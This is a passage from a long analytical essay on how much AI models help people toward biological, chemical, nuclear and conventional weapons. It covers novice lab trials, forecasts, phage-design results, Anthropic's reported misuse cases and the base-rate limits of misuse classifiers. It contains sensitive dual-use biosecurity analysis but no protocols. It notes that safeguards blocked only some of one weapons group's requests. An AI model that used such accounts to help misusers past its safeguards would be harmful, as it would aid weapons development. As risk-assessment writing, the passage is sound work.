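The AI group also got further through the tasks. Hong and colleagues divided the four later tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI group completed each step except the final one of the DNA task.

The result across the 21 steps is less decisive than it sounds. A person who reaches the fifth step of a task has also passed the first four, so a group that gets more people started will tend to stay ahead for the rest of that task. The 21 steps are therefore closer to four pieces of evidence, and those four come from the same people. When the researchers modelled progress within each task, the probability that AI helped ranged from 81% to 96%. AI probably did help beginners start and get further, at least modestly.

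A head start could matter outside a trial, because people who give up early never reach the hard part. Both groups reported similar levels of frustration and effort throughout, though I would have expected patient advice to also make the work less discouraging.

### What forecasters had expected

Before the results came out, 77 people predicted them for the Forecasting Research Institute. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median prediction was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would finish. Forecasters with strong track records came closest, at 8% and 16%. The 17 virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%.

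The virologists expected beginners to find the work much easier than the beginners did. This goes against the common suspicion that experts exaggerate how hard their own work is. It fits better with Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's observation that people who have had a skill for decades forget having to learn it, though 17 people is a small group.

The forecasters also estimated the chance that people would cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028, whether by accident or on purpose. After they saw the results, their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. When they imagined a future trial in which 25% of the AI group finished and only 5% of the internet group did, it rose to 0.7%, roughly double the original estimate. They therefore judged that even a fivefold gain in the share of beginners who finish the laboratory work would raise the risk much less than fivefold. These estimates are opinions,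 but the forecasters gave them after learning how wrong their forecasts could be.

### Videos, photographs and fading enthusiasm

Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, above any single AI model. The AI group averaged 23 prompts a day and consulted its models more often than any one website. Its members could choose between several models, which may have split the ratings, so the result doesn't show that video was more useful than AI as a whole. Still, it makes sense that someone learning to handle cells would rather watch someone do it than read a description.

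Users can also show a model photographs of their work, but two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded one. Between the second and eighth weeks, the AI group came to think the models were helping them less, while the internet group grew more convinced that AI would have helped them.

In Active Site's trial, people who used AI more did no better at growing cells. AISI reports that in its own laboratory studies, beginners with AI could succeed at hard tasks, and those who used it more were more likely to succeed. But it has published no figures for these studies and does not say how people without AI did. The heavier users may also have succeeded because they were keener and tried harder. METR suggests in its essay that a trial like Active Site's could underestimate what AI can do in practice, because many participants were slow to learn how to use it well.

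### Wrong choices at the computer

The AI group had the lower success rate only on the DNA task. In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio and RAND reviewed participants' chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks to find out why.

Participants had to work out at the computer which pieces of DNA to use and which standard method would join them, then join them at the bench. In the original count, 60 people in the AI group asked for materials, and 56 of them asked for the right ones. Only 12 of those 56 (21%) went on to succeed. Most people seemed to know what to do but lack the skill to do it.

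Rodriguez and colleagues noticed that many of the 56 people had asked for several pieces of DNA, including the right ones. Because people might not have used the right pieces they asked for, the researchers recounted based on each person's notebook entry for their last attempt.

| AI group, DNA task | People |
|---|---|
| Assigned to the group | 77 |
| Asked for any materials | 60 |
| Seemed to have asked for the right ones | 56 |
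| Used the right pieces in their last attempt | 33 |
| Also used the right method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Only 29 people, then, had a plan that could have worked. Twelve successes out of 29 is 41%, about twice the original 21%.

In the recount, 31 of the 48 people who asked for materials and did not succeed ended with a plan that could not have worked, however skilled they were. The other 17 had a workable plan and still failed. Bad choices at the computer therefore account for more of the failures than missing skill does, but missing skill remains a serious obstacle, since most people with a workable plan did not get it to work, even with unlimited attempts in a well-equipped laboratory.

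As a rough upper estimate, if the 31 had started with workable plans and succeeded at the same 41% rate, about 13 more people would have completed the task. The total would have been 25 out of 77, or 32% instead of 16%, well above the internet group's 18%. But the 31 would probably have done worse, because people who choose correctly are likely to be more careful or more able, and some of the 31 would have failed at the bench for other reasons. This is why Rodriguez and colleagues say only that the success rate at the bench could be "as high as" 41%.

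We also can't tell from the recount how the internet group's choices compared. Hong and colleagues found that both groups asked for the right materials at similar rates, but they used the same loose measure that misled them about the AI group. If the rates were in fact similar, the models' bad advice mostly replaced mistakes that beginners would have made anyway.

It is also not always clear whether the model or the beginner was at fault. The transcripts show that the models often gave wrong advice, but the 2025 models also did much worse on poorly phrased questions, which beginners often ask. SecureBio had already argued that people overrate the skill barrier, so its researchers did not start without a view. However, the recount depends mainly on what participants wrote in their own notebooks, which leaves fairly little room for interpretation.

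This result gives some support to both sides of the argument about tacit knowledge. Dozens of people took wrong plans to the bench, which fits Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's claim that untrained users cannot tell good advice from bad. But choosing the right pieces of DNA is explicit knowledge. Somebody could have written down the correct answer in a line or two, so failures at that step provide little evidence about skills that no text can teach.

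Better advice on this one task would not have changed the main result much either. Only 18% of the AI group completed the production step, so without improvement there too, at most 18% could have finished all three core tasks.

### Better answers in 2026, and who can check them

Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make the consequential mistakes 2025 models made, and that they handle poorly written questions much better. They expect that future trials could find more uplift. The finding is about the models' answers and doesn't show how much better beginners would do with the newer models. But the improvement removes one of the clearest reasons why the AI group did badly.

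Current models do worse on a harder test. *BenchBench-Cloning* (October 2026) measures how well they plan complete experiments in molecular cloning, the routine work of copying and joining DNA. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored 30.6% overall and passed 27% of the time on the 50 tasks that required a full written protocol. The models could do many of the separate operations but did not reliably combine them into a working plan. They rarely failed because they lacked basic knowledge.

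These results are compatible because Active Site simplified its DNA task. A model can stop making a few specific errors in a simplified task and still usually fail to design a whole experiment.

The benchmark also gives a rough idea of how much it helps to be able to check advice. Given ten attempts at each of the 50 protocols, GPT-6 Astra solved 36 (72%) at least once. Someone who could always recognise a working protocol among the ten attempts would therefore get one 72% of the time, compared with about 27% for someone who took the first answer. Failing plans usually looked complete and well reasoned, and only a person who already understood the experiment would see the mistakes. A beginner could try several plans in the laboratory and keep the one that worked, but that would use up materials and take weeks.

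### Much larger gains on screen

AI has helped beginners far more when the whole task is on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments eight sets of hard questions and computer tasks. Ten had no science background and alternated between working with AI and without it. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program, and each worked either with AI or without it throughout. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

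People with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as people with only the internet, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The absolute scores are less dramatic. The blog post *Novice Uplift?* points out that accuracy rose from about 5% to about 17%, so the AI users still got roughly five answers in six wrong. (Dividing 17 by 5 gives 3.4. The published ratio is presumably higher because it comes from a statistical model that adjusts for differences between people and questions.)

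On three of the four tests for which Zhang and colleagues had experts' scores, beginners with AI did better than the experts. The experts worked without AI and had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so this doesn't mean the beginners had become experts. The models often scored higher alone than beginners did with their help, so some beginners must have asked for the wrong things or discarded good answers.

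AISI tested whether non-experts could write a feasible laboratory protocol, a task closer to laboratory work but still done on paper. The odds of succeeding were 4.7 times as high for those using AI as for those using the internet alone (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds exaggerate the difference if read as probabilities. For example, if 10% of the internet group had written a feasible protocol (an invented figure), 4.7 times the odds would mean that about 34% of the AI group had.

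The gap between these results and Active Site's is hard to attribute to the models, because participants in the trial and in the study by Zhang and colleagues could use some of the same ones, including o3 and Claude Opus 4. The lowest plausible effect in the computer study, 2.63, is just above the highest plausible effect on a typical laboratory task, 2.62. That 0.01 difference means little, because one study measured accuracy and the other completed work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, concludes that uplift may be substantially greater for digital analysis than for physical work.

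The reanalysis makes this division less clear, because choosing pieces of DNA was a purely digital problem and the 2025 models still gave poor help with it. How well the models help may depend on who states the problem. The questions in the computer study, some of them from SecureBio's virology test, were fully stated, while beginners in the laboratory first had to notice that there was a choice to make. The models also scored higher without a beginner, which fits this explanation. If so, some of the gap between tests and practice should shrink as models get better at asking for the information they need, even if nobody's manual skills improve.

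### Two very small trials

The other published laboratory trials are too small to be conclusive. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in which ten employees with no laboratory experience attempted a standard three-day procedure. All ten had the internet, and five also had OpenAI's o1. Three of the five with o1 succeeded on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it.

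If AI had made no difference, random assignment would still produce a gap at least that large in AI's favour about one time in four. The second attempts add little evidence. Four of the five AI users had succeeded by then. The paper reports three of five for the internet group, but its account of the separate attempts adds up to only two. Staff helped anyone who got stuck, which probably narrowed the difference between the groups.

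The pilot is more useful for its observations. While preparing it, the researchers tried a version of ChatGPT that could use video and sound, but it kept telling volunteers to press a red button on machines that had none. The volunteers mostly went back to reading text. o1 did not make this mistake, but people complained that its answers were too long and slowed them down. Anthropic ran a laboratory trial in 2025 and found no evidence of uplift, but the trial had only eight participants, so only a very large effect would have shown up.

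### Waiting for a trial with 2026 models

Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial with 2026 models. The closest study is in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which the AI company Reflection released in November. Beginners wrote plans for a hypothetical project with help from either an early version of Beam or Kimi K3, an existing Chinese model. The study was small, its result was not statistically significant, and nobody tried the plans in a laboratory. It also compared one AI model with another, which helps estimate the marginal risk of releasing Beam but doesn't measure how much either model helps beyond what the internet already provides. Reflection says it is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

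According to R&D World, Anthropic said in its September 2026 documentation for Claude Fable 5.1 that the model could lower the barriers to chemical and biological weapons for someone with a basic technical background. This classification is cautious, and it concerns people who may know more than Active Site's beginners and be better able to use the advice.

Trial results lag behind the newest models partly because the trials take so long. Active Site's trial took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million, and four leading models came out while participants were still in the laboratory. In an essay, METR proposes repeating such trials about every six months, on a schedule not tied to any one model's release, and says that skilled staff are harder to find than the money.

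The forecasters who had seen the 2025 results expected little change if the study were repeated. Their median prediction was that 7% of the AI group would finish using 2026 models, rising to 11% in 2030. The 7% figure may now be too low, because they made their predictions before Rodriguez and colleagues showed how much of the trouble with the DNA task came from bad choices at the computer.

Repeating the trial at the same size might not show whether AI helps. If 6.6% of the internet group again finished and AI doubled the odds, about 12% of the AI group would finish, and a trial would need roughly 300 to 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Giving people more time might work better, since higher completion rates make differences easier to detect. Adding a third group working from an expert-checked plan would also help. Bad advice could not explain that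 group's failures, so they would show more directly how far missing skill holds beginners back.

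## What AI adds for trained scientists, and telling research from misuse

The beginners in Active Site's trial had to learn everything at once, whereas a working biologist may need only a good answer to one difficult question. Some people who work on AI and biosecurity therefore expect chatbots to give trained scientists dangerous help some time before chatbots can get a beginner through a whole project. If they are right, safety tests that signal danger only when beginners succeed would do so late.

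### Who gains most from the same help

Suppose a project has five independent stages, and AI helps with only one of them. All the numbers here are invented.

| Person | What AI changes | Chance of success without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner, 0.1 at every stage | One stage rises from 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.001% | 0.005% |
| Biologist with one gap, 0.9 at four stages and 0.1 at the fifth | The weak stage rises from 0.1 to 0.5 | 6.6% | 33% |
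| Veteran, 0.9 at every stage | One stage rises from 0.9 to 0.95 | 59% | 62% |

The same help makes the beginner and the biologist with one gap each five times as likely to succeed. The beginner's chance is still negligible, but the biologist's rises by 26 percentage points. The veteran gains little because he or she had little left to improve.

By this argument, the people to worry about are those with partial training. Aum Shinrikyo's head biologist, a virologist who was working on bacteria, is a fairly close example. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley would probably doubt that such a person has only one gap, because she thinks experience with one agent helps little with another. If she is right, many trained people who take up something new belong closer to the first row than the second.

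There is little direct evidence about how much AI helps trained people. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on attempts to misuse its models, Anthropic says that models from 2025 were well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. For today's models, the company says the evidence is no longer certain and it cannot rule out such help. This does not show how large the help is.

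Kaelber (2026), who works on AI-assisted bioengineering, says in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* that AI tools already beat experts at certain biological design tasks, in ways that let moderately skilled people alter existing viruses. He says the biggest change in protein design has been the share of designs that work when made, which rose from about one in a thousand in 2022 to about half in 2025. At those rates, the average number of designs a team would have to make and test to find one that worked fell from about 1,000 to about two.

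A rise like that helps a great deal, but only if someone has a laboratory, because no one else can make even two designs. Kaelber also points out that the tools that matter most for this work are not chatbots, so trials that give people a chatbot don't measure this kind of help. He adds that the tools can't invent a wholly new virus or replace the supply chain that a laboratory depends on.

Trials with trained people are harder to design than trials with beginners because trained people vary more in experience. One virologist may have worked for three years and another for twenty. Researchers could control for this by giving each scientist two matched, harmless tasks, one with AI and one without, and comparing that scientist's results. Half the scientists would start with AI, so that practice on the first task didn't favour either condition. Trained people would also finish more often than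 beginners, so researchers wouldn't have to draw conclusions from only nine completions.

### Fewer people, and easier to notice

Those who worry more about novices reply that there are far more of them. An earlier calculation assumed that one American adult in a million wants to carry out a biological attack, which gave about five such people with a biology degree and 260 without one. On those figures, AI adds more risk through the biology graduates than through the others only if it raises each graduate's chance of success by more than 52 times as many percentage points as each other person's.

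In the table above, the biologist's gain is more than 6,000 times the beginner's, so the five biologists matter more than the 260 beginners. But if a much better AI raised a beginner's chance of success to 0.5 at each of the five stages, the beginner's overall chance would rise from almost nothing to about 3%. The 260 beginners would then add about eight expected successes in total, compared with 1.3 from five biologists with one gap each. The two sides may therefore be describing different times. Trained people gain first, while AI helps with only some stages, and novices as a group overtake them if it ever helps with the whole project.

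A second reply is that trained people are more visible, because they work in institutions that record what they order and have colleagues who know what they are supposed to be doing. This is true of most of them, but the same institutions also make unusual work look normal. Bruce Ivins worked in such an institution, and if the FBI was right that he sent the anthrax letters of 2001, investigators still took years to settle on him.

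The third reply is that trained people could already do harm and almost never do. They hold back mostly for reasons other than ignorance, and AI advice would not change those reasons. This seems right about people acting alone, but it is less reassuring about governments, which can pay scientists to work on a weapons programme even if none of them previously wanted to hurt anyone.

National security specialists seem to worry more about AI helping novices than about it helping trained scientists. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports a survey of more than 100 of them by the Institute for Security and Technology. Seventy per cent thought that AI meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or that it will within two to three years. They thought the main threat was that AI would make this easier for less-skilled actors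 and for states. But states aren't clearly novices, because a country with little experience of such weapons may still have excellent biologists.

### A list of poisons that nobody made

Design tools are the kind of AI that can help trained people most. Two public results give some idea of how far a design is from something that works.

*Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and Invernizzi, 2022) describes how a drug-discovery company used its own software to look for toxic molecules. The work began as a thought experiment, according to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022), which calls the result a "wake-up call" for the field. In under six hours, the software listed tens of thousands of molecules that it predicted to be toxic. Some were known chemical warfare agents and others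 were new structures predicted to be even more toxic, but nobody made or tested any of them.

The company presented the result at a Swiss conference on chemical and biological threats, and the team briefed the White House's science office, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*. But von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, called the fear of AI inventing chemical weapons unreasonable, "as if we didn't already have enough of them".

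Von Csefalvay's joke has a serious point, which is that people who want a chemical weapon have never been short of candidate chemicals. Another 10,000 don't help someone who can't make the ones already known. Aum used a nerve agent that chemists had known about for decades, and its difficulties were in making and using it.

*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a recent review of AI in cancer drug design, gives what seems the fairest reading of the study. The study showed how easily people can redirect a tool built for medicine and how many candidates the search then produces, but not that the new molecules are as toxic as predicted. The list included known agents, which suggests that the predictions had some validity, but predictions are less reliable for molecules unlike those the software was trained on.

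### Sixteen working viruses

The second result did extend to living things, though ones harmless to people. A bacteriophage, or phage, is a virus that infects bacteria. In September 2025, researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute released a preprint, *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models*. They had used AI models that work on genetic sequences instead of words to write complete phage genomes, with a well-studied natural phage called ΦX174 as the template. King, Driscoll and colleagues (this is Samuel King, not the builder of the robot scientist Adam) published the work in *Science* in August 2026 under almost the same title, without the word "novel".

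Schneier (2026), in *AI Is Learning to Write Genetic Code*, quotes a news report that gives the numbers at each stage.

| Stage | Designs |
|---|---|
| Generated by the models | About 700,000 |
| Selected, built and tested | 285 |
| Produced a working phage | 16 |

Of the designs that the team tested, 16, or about 5.6%, worked. Others among the 700,000 might have worked too, but nobody built them, and the researchers had picked the ones that looked most promising to test. Some of the 16 attacked their bacteria more effectively than the natural phage did. A mixture of them also cleared bacteria that had evolved resistance to the natural phage, according to CAS, a chemical information service. Doctors might one day want such phages for this reason.

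The phages' novelty is disputed. In *Did AI synthesize novel viruses?*, a long critique published in December, eukaryote (2026), a blogger with some academic background in phages, answers "not really". The essay compares the model to a chatbot that has studied many copies of *The Rime of the Ancient Mariner*. When given the opening line and asked for a long poem about a man who kills an albatross, the chatbot produces one. On this view, the result shows that the chatbot knows the *Ancient Mariner* but leaves open whether it can write poetry.

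An earlier writer had the same change of mind. *guess i was wrong about aixbio risks* withdraws an alarmed post after its author noticed that the AI-designed genomes were all more than 90% similar to existing phages. But Plenty of Room's *Is the age of generative biology here?*, which also finds the template obvious, says that some of the phages would count as new species by some standards. Both can be true because, by a common convention, two phages belong to different species if their genomes are less than 95% the same, so a phage can be over 90% similar to a known one and still be a new species. ΦX174's genome has about 5,400 letters, so a 7% difference would mean nearly 400 changes, many of which could have been fatal to the phage.

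It is harder to tell how much of this the AI contributed. A review of the preprint on PREreview praises the laboratory work but criticises the lack of explicit baselines. If people had altered the same phage to the same extent by some simpler means and 5% of their versions had worked, the models added nothing, but if only one in a million had worked, the models added a great deal. This is the same problem as measuring uplift, with a model in place of a person. One phage the models designed uses a protein only distantly related to the natural one, which is evidence that they contributed something. But designs closer to ΦX174 worked more often, which points the other way.

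A sequence can also look right and still not work as a genome. *From prompts to genomes*, an October 2026 article, calls the new bottleneck "feasibility, not fluency", because the parts of a genome have to work together inside a living cell. The difficulty should grow quickly with length. ΦX174 has 11 genes. If a design needed all 11 to work, and each had an independent 77% chance of working, about 5.6% of designs would succeed, which matches the team's result. At the same rate per gene, a genome of 100 genes would work about once in 200 billion attempts. This calculation is much too simple, since genes are not independent and the models will improve, but it shows why CAS expects building and screening, rather than computing, to hold the field back as genomes get longer.

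The critique is mostly right about what the team achieved, but it would be a mistake to rely on it for long. Scientific American reports that the model is open-source and that others have already adapted it to new tasks. Doni Bloomfield, a Fordham law professor who works on biosecurity, told the magazine that researchers should be very cautious about extending the work to viruses that infect more complex life. Even eukaryote, who thinks the achievement is smaller than the headlines suggest, wants this line of research to stop.

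### Five cases that Anthropic made public

Neither design result involved anyone who meant harm. Anthropic's September 2026 report is the nearest thing to public evidence about what happens when trained people bring questionable biology work to a chatbot. It covers December 2025 to August 2026 and describes five cases in which the company thought scientists were using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. Anthropic says that, to its knowledge, no private company had published such evidence before.

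Three of the cases were mainly about viruses and two mainly about toxins. All the users were working scientists in places where Anthropic doesn't offer its models. Some wanted help planning experiments or analysing data, and others wanted help writing grant applications and progress reports. In one case, Claude drafted a complete grant application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis and the experimental design. In another, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with weaker models over several weeks, and Anthropic judged the help mainly clerical. The toxin projects had largely medical aims, such as developing new painkillers.

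Anthropic does not claim that any of these people intended harm, and it withheld the names of the scientists, institutions and countries. It says the cases are evidence that states of concern are doing significant dual-use research and that their scientists want to use American AI for it, but not evidence of an imminent threat. It banned the accounts and restricts what its newest models will do in biology.

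The company also looked at 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian biology, even though the company searched only where it had most reason for suspicion. Some had notable dual-use potential, but Gounder (2026) points out in *Anthropic report* that the company didn't say how many. These findings may be more informative than the five cases, which Anthropic chose because they were notable.

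Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, was more cautious than the company. He told Gounder that biological research is "multi-use", with civilian, defensive and offensive purposes. He said all of the research concerned current threats to public health, so the choice of topic is not suspicious in itself. A military institute might be involved to protect troops, which is why the American military studies infectious diseases. He concluded that nobody could tell from the published cases whether the work was related to a weapons programme.

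Neither Koblentz nor Anthropic accused anyone, so they agree on more than the headlines suggested. They differ over how much to infer from the scientists' efforts to get access. Anthropic treats these efforts as a warning sign. Koblentz accepts that they could reflect a wish for secrecy, which can indicate a weapons programme, but thinks they could equally come from ambitious scientists who want the best tools for their careers. Another expert, who asked Gounder not to name them, said much the same. Career ambition seems the likelier explanation for most such users, if only because ordinary scientists far outnumber those working on weapons. Anthropic's view gains some support from its having seen the full conversations, which Koblentz has not, but the company also has an interest in showing that its safeguards catch misuse.

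### What topic, purpose and affiliation reveal

A clue to someone's intentions is useful only to the extent that guilty people show it more often than innocent people do. Suppose that one in 100,000 scientists who use an AI model works for an offensive weapons programme (an invented figure), and that such scientists are ten times as likely as others to belong to a military institute. Learning that a user belongs to a military institute raises the chance that they work for a weapons programme from one in 100,000 to about one in 10,000. Two more clues of the same strength would raise it to about 1%.

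That 1% holds only if the clues are independent, and they usually aren't. Military laboratories study dangerous diseases for defensive reasons, so a scientist who works at one is also likely to study an alarming topic. Treating the affiliation and the topic as separate grounds for suspicion therefore counts some of the same evidence twice.

The stated purpose is even weaker evidence, since anyone can write "vaccine research." Anthropic observes that people who openly announce a harmful aim are probably not very sophisticated, and that a capable group would make its requests look beneficial. If so, a real vaccine researcher and a clever weapons scientist would both say they aim to cure disease, so a company learns almost nothing from that claim and shouldn't hold it against the researcher.

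A user may also be sincere but mistaken about the purpose of their work. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the organisation behind much of the Soviet biological weapons programme. It employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic science or defence work. Truthful answers from those researchers about their intentions would have been reassuring but would not have helped anyone find the programme.

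Koblentz said he would instead look at the researcher's past publications and interests, the institution and its connections, the source of the money, and any other evidence that the country has an active weapons programme. Almost none of this appears in a conversation with a chatbot. Governments have some of it, and AI companies have the conversations, so neither is well placed to judge alone.

### Why most people whom a filter flags are innocent

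AI companies can't investigate every user in this way, so they start with a classifier, a program that flags worrying requests. Suppose one million people use a model for biology and ten of them intend serious harm, the same rate of one in 100,000. A very good classifier would catch nine of the ten and wrongly flag only 1% of everyone else.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Intend harm (10 people) | 9 | 1 |
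| Do not (999,990 people) | About 10,000 | About 990,000 |

Of the roughly 10,000 people the classifier flags, nine intend harm, or about one in 1,100. The classifier catches nearly all the people who intend harm and wrongly flags only 1% of innocent users, but there are so many innocent users that they make up almost all of its flags. For even half of its flags to be right, it could wrongly flag only about one innocent user in 110,000.

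A second check helps most when it uses different evidence. If investigators examined the flagged accounts this way and were again right about 90% of the guilty and 99% of the innocent, about eight guilty and 100 innocent people would remain flagged, so about one in 13 would be guilty. If they only reread the same messages, they would tend to repeat the classifier's mistakes, and the improvement would be much smaller. Checking the flagged accounts at an hour each would take 10,000 hours, or more than five years of full-time work for one person.

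A company's response to a flag should depend on how much that response would harm an innocent person. Refusing to answer one question does little harm, so 10,000 refusals might be justified if they hinder nine people who could kill thousands. The same flags would not justify reporting 10,000 scientists to the police.

The real rates are unknown and hard to learn. A bank that flags a payment usually finds out later whether it was fraud, because the customer complains. Anthropic banned the scientists in its five cases and may never learn what they were doing, so it can't calculate how often its suspicions are correct. It concluded that no classifier can reliably identify intent in highly technical dual-use work. The toxin projects went largely unblocked because the company had built its classifier to keep novices from obtaining known, potentially catastrophic weapons, and these were trained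 scientists working on new compounds.

### Two arguments that prove too much

A great deal of biology could be misused, including most work to develop vaccines and painkillers. The potential for misuse is a reason to look more closely at a project, but it doesn't show which of two projects to look at first. If one project has a one in 1,000 chance of contributing to an attack that kills ten people, and another has a one in a million chance of contributing to an epidemic that kills 1.4 million, the number of deaths that GovAI's estimate implied, then the expected deaths are 0.01 and 1.4. Both projects are dual use, but the second is 140 times as dangerous. Anthropic's five cases probably differ by at least this much, because some viruses can spread from person to person and toxins can't.

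The label also leaves out the benefits. Kaelber expects AI tools in biology to produce cures before they cause harm, and thinks anyone who wants to restrict the tools has to weigh that. A project's benefits don't make it safer, but they may justify handling two equally risky projects differently if one could lead to a treatment for a common disease and the other would mostly produce a publication.

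It is also easy to overuse the argument that a request is harmless because the person still lacks something else, such as a material, a skill or a working laboratory. This is often correct for a beginner, but a trained scientist may have everything except the answer. The same question about how to interpret an experiment could come from a student who will never go near a laboratory or from a team that has been stuck on it for a month.

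An AI company usually can't see which of the other ingredients a user has. In one of the virus cases, though, the labels on the researcher's data suggested that the group probably already had the virus. Anthropic still rated its models' contribution as limited, which it attributed to the weakness of the models the researcher had been using.

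## Where materials and access limit harm, and where they do not

How much harm AI can add depends on what stays scarce once knowledge is plentiful, and this varies a great deal between kinds of harm. A virologist may already have everything needed to cause harm except the right information. Hardly any physicist has plutonium, however, and a chatbot can't supply it.

### Nuclear weapons

In the 1960s, the American weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, ran the Nth Country Experiment to find out how hard it would be for another country to design a nuclear bomb. It hired a few physicists with recent doctorates and no weapons experience, and asked them to produce a design from published sources. Within about three years they had one that the laboratory considered credible. The conclusion that later became public was that design knowledge was not the main obstacle to building a bomb.

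The physicists at Livermore only had to finish a design on paper. By MacKenzie and Spinardi's account, the Soviet Union needed four years to copy a bomb from a spy's description, but its engineers had to make the plutonium and build a bomb that worked. The two cases suggest that most of the difficulty comes after the design.

Making the fissile material for a bomb, either highly enriched uranium or plutonium, takes a very expensive industrial plant, and other governments look for such plants. The Manhattan Project, which built the first bombs, spent more than 80% of its money on the sites that produced these materials and only about 4% on Los Alamos, where the designers worked. If a machine had done all of Los Alamos's work for free, the project would still have cost about 96% as much. Modern plants are cheaper, so the proportions would be different today, but a group still couldn't build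 a bomb without the material.

Fissile material is the clearest real example of a bottleneck. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency keep accounts of the material in civilian facilities, which makes it harder to divert any unnoticed.

The difficulty of getting nuclear material stops individuals and small groups almost completely, but it mostly just slows down a determined state. North Korea tested its first nuclear device in 2006 despite years of international pressure, and AI could help engineers in another such country build and run their plants faster.

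### Chemical weapons

The ingredients of chemical weapons are easier to get than plutonium, because industry uses many of them for ordinary products. Governments control the most worrying ones under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty that came into force in 1997 and now has 193 member states. Members must declare which chemicals on the treaty's three lists their industries make and use. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) visit plants to check these declarations. The OPCW also oversaw the destruction of all declared stockpiles, which finished in 2023.

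The Chemical Weapons Convention depends on honest declarations. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up the stockpile it had declared, but OPCW investigators later concluded that its air force had carried out further chemical attacks. As with nuclear weapons, a state that is willing to lie can get round a limit that would stop most people.

Quantity also matters more for chemicals than for pathogens, because chemicals don't multiply. Someone who wants to hurt ten times as many people needs roughly ten times as much, or a much better way of spreading it. Making more requires more purchases and more dangerous work, which give other people more chances to notice. Delivery is a separate problem, because air dilutes a gas quickly. Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained chemists and attacked a crowded subway, but it killed far fewer people than that effort might suggest.

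AI can help with some of this on paper, but the drug-discovery software that listed predicted poisons didn't make any of them. It is difficult to say more because researchers have paid less attention to testing AI for chemical risks than for biological ones, as Bengio and colleagues point out.

### Biological weapons

Tracking quantities works for plutonium because a theft leaves the stock short by the amount taken. It works badly for organisms because they grow, so a laboratory can lose control of some of a culture and still have as much as before. Many dangerous organisms also exist in nature, and the equipment for growing them is also used to make vaccines. The Biological Weapons Convention has been in force since 1975, but it has no inspectors like those of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW).

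Experts disagree about how much the remaining shortages matter. Bengio and colleagues cite some who think novices still face significant challenges in getting equipment, obtaining regulated materials and carrying out complex procedures. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks lack of materials seldom stopped a weapons programme. The experts disagree partly because they have different people in mind. A state programme, or a biologist in a well-equipped institute, can simply order most things, while a beginner with no institution has to explain to a seller who they are and why they want the item.

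Neither side has good evidence about how often this stops anyone, because abandoned attempts leave little trace. Bengio and colleagues add that laws and treaties restrict realistic tests of how much AI helps with weapons, and that governments keep much of the relevant data secret, especially data about what states are doing.

A trained person can now get AI design software for biology, though the software doesn't supply a laboratory. One survey that Bengio and colleagues cite rated 23% of the best-performing AI tools for biology as having high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those were fully open source, so about one in seven of the best tools were both. Another survey found that only 3% of 375 biological AI tools had any safeguards.

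Materials therefore limit biological weapons less than nuclear or chemical ones, and the limit is weakest for the people who know most. Nobody has measured how much it holds back everyone else, which is one of the more important gaps in the evidence. Proposals to screen orders for synthetic DNA are meant to strengthen this limit.

### Conventional weapons

Anthropic's September 2026 report, which describes the five biology cases, also covers six cases involving conventional weapons such as missiles and drones. Three were in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. In four of them, people used Claude to write software for weapons or for choosing targets. The other two involved purchasing and gathering intelligence. The people writing weapons software already had the hardware and knew how to work with it.

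The Yemeni group was working on a guided rocket and two missile programmes, and used Claude in place of human software engineers. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many but not all of its requests. The group then fired a rocket in a field test. The test appears to have failed, because within hours the group asked Claude what had gone wrong.

With AI, the group may no longer have needed to recruit programmers, who are probably hard to find in northern Yemen. It still needed a rocket, a launch site and people who could prepare the rocket, and the failure used up the rocket. AI might also ease this hardware limit, since better software and simulation could mean fewer failures. Anthropic also found that the group had built simulation tools that run without Claude, so banning the accounts doesn't take those tools away.

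Anthropic saw no sign of a field test in the other development cases. A team of Russian freelancers, for example, wrote software for a swarm of attack drones, tried it in simulation and loaded it onto real circuit boards. Anthropic could see only the part of each project that went through Claude, so some may have been further along.

AI can also do much of the paperwork for buying goods. One user, who claimed to be a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau, had Claude and other software look up prices, combine spreadsheets and draft correspondence for orders of about 40 items each. Anthropic says this kind of work is hard to detect because each request looks like ordinary office business. The buyer still needed a seller who would agree and someone to pay. Anthropic mostly describes what the buyer was trying to get, so we can't tell how many more goods arrived because of the AI's help.

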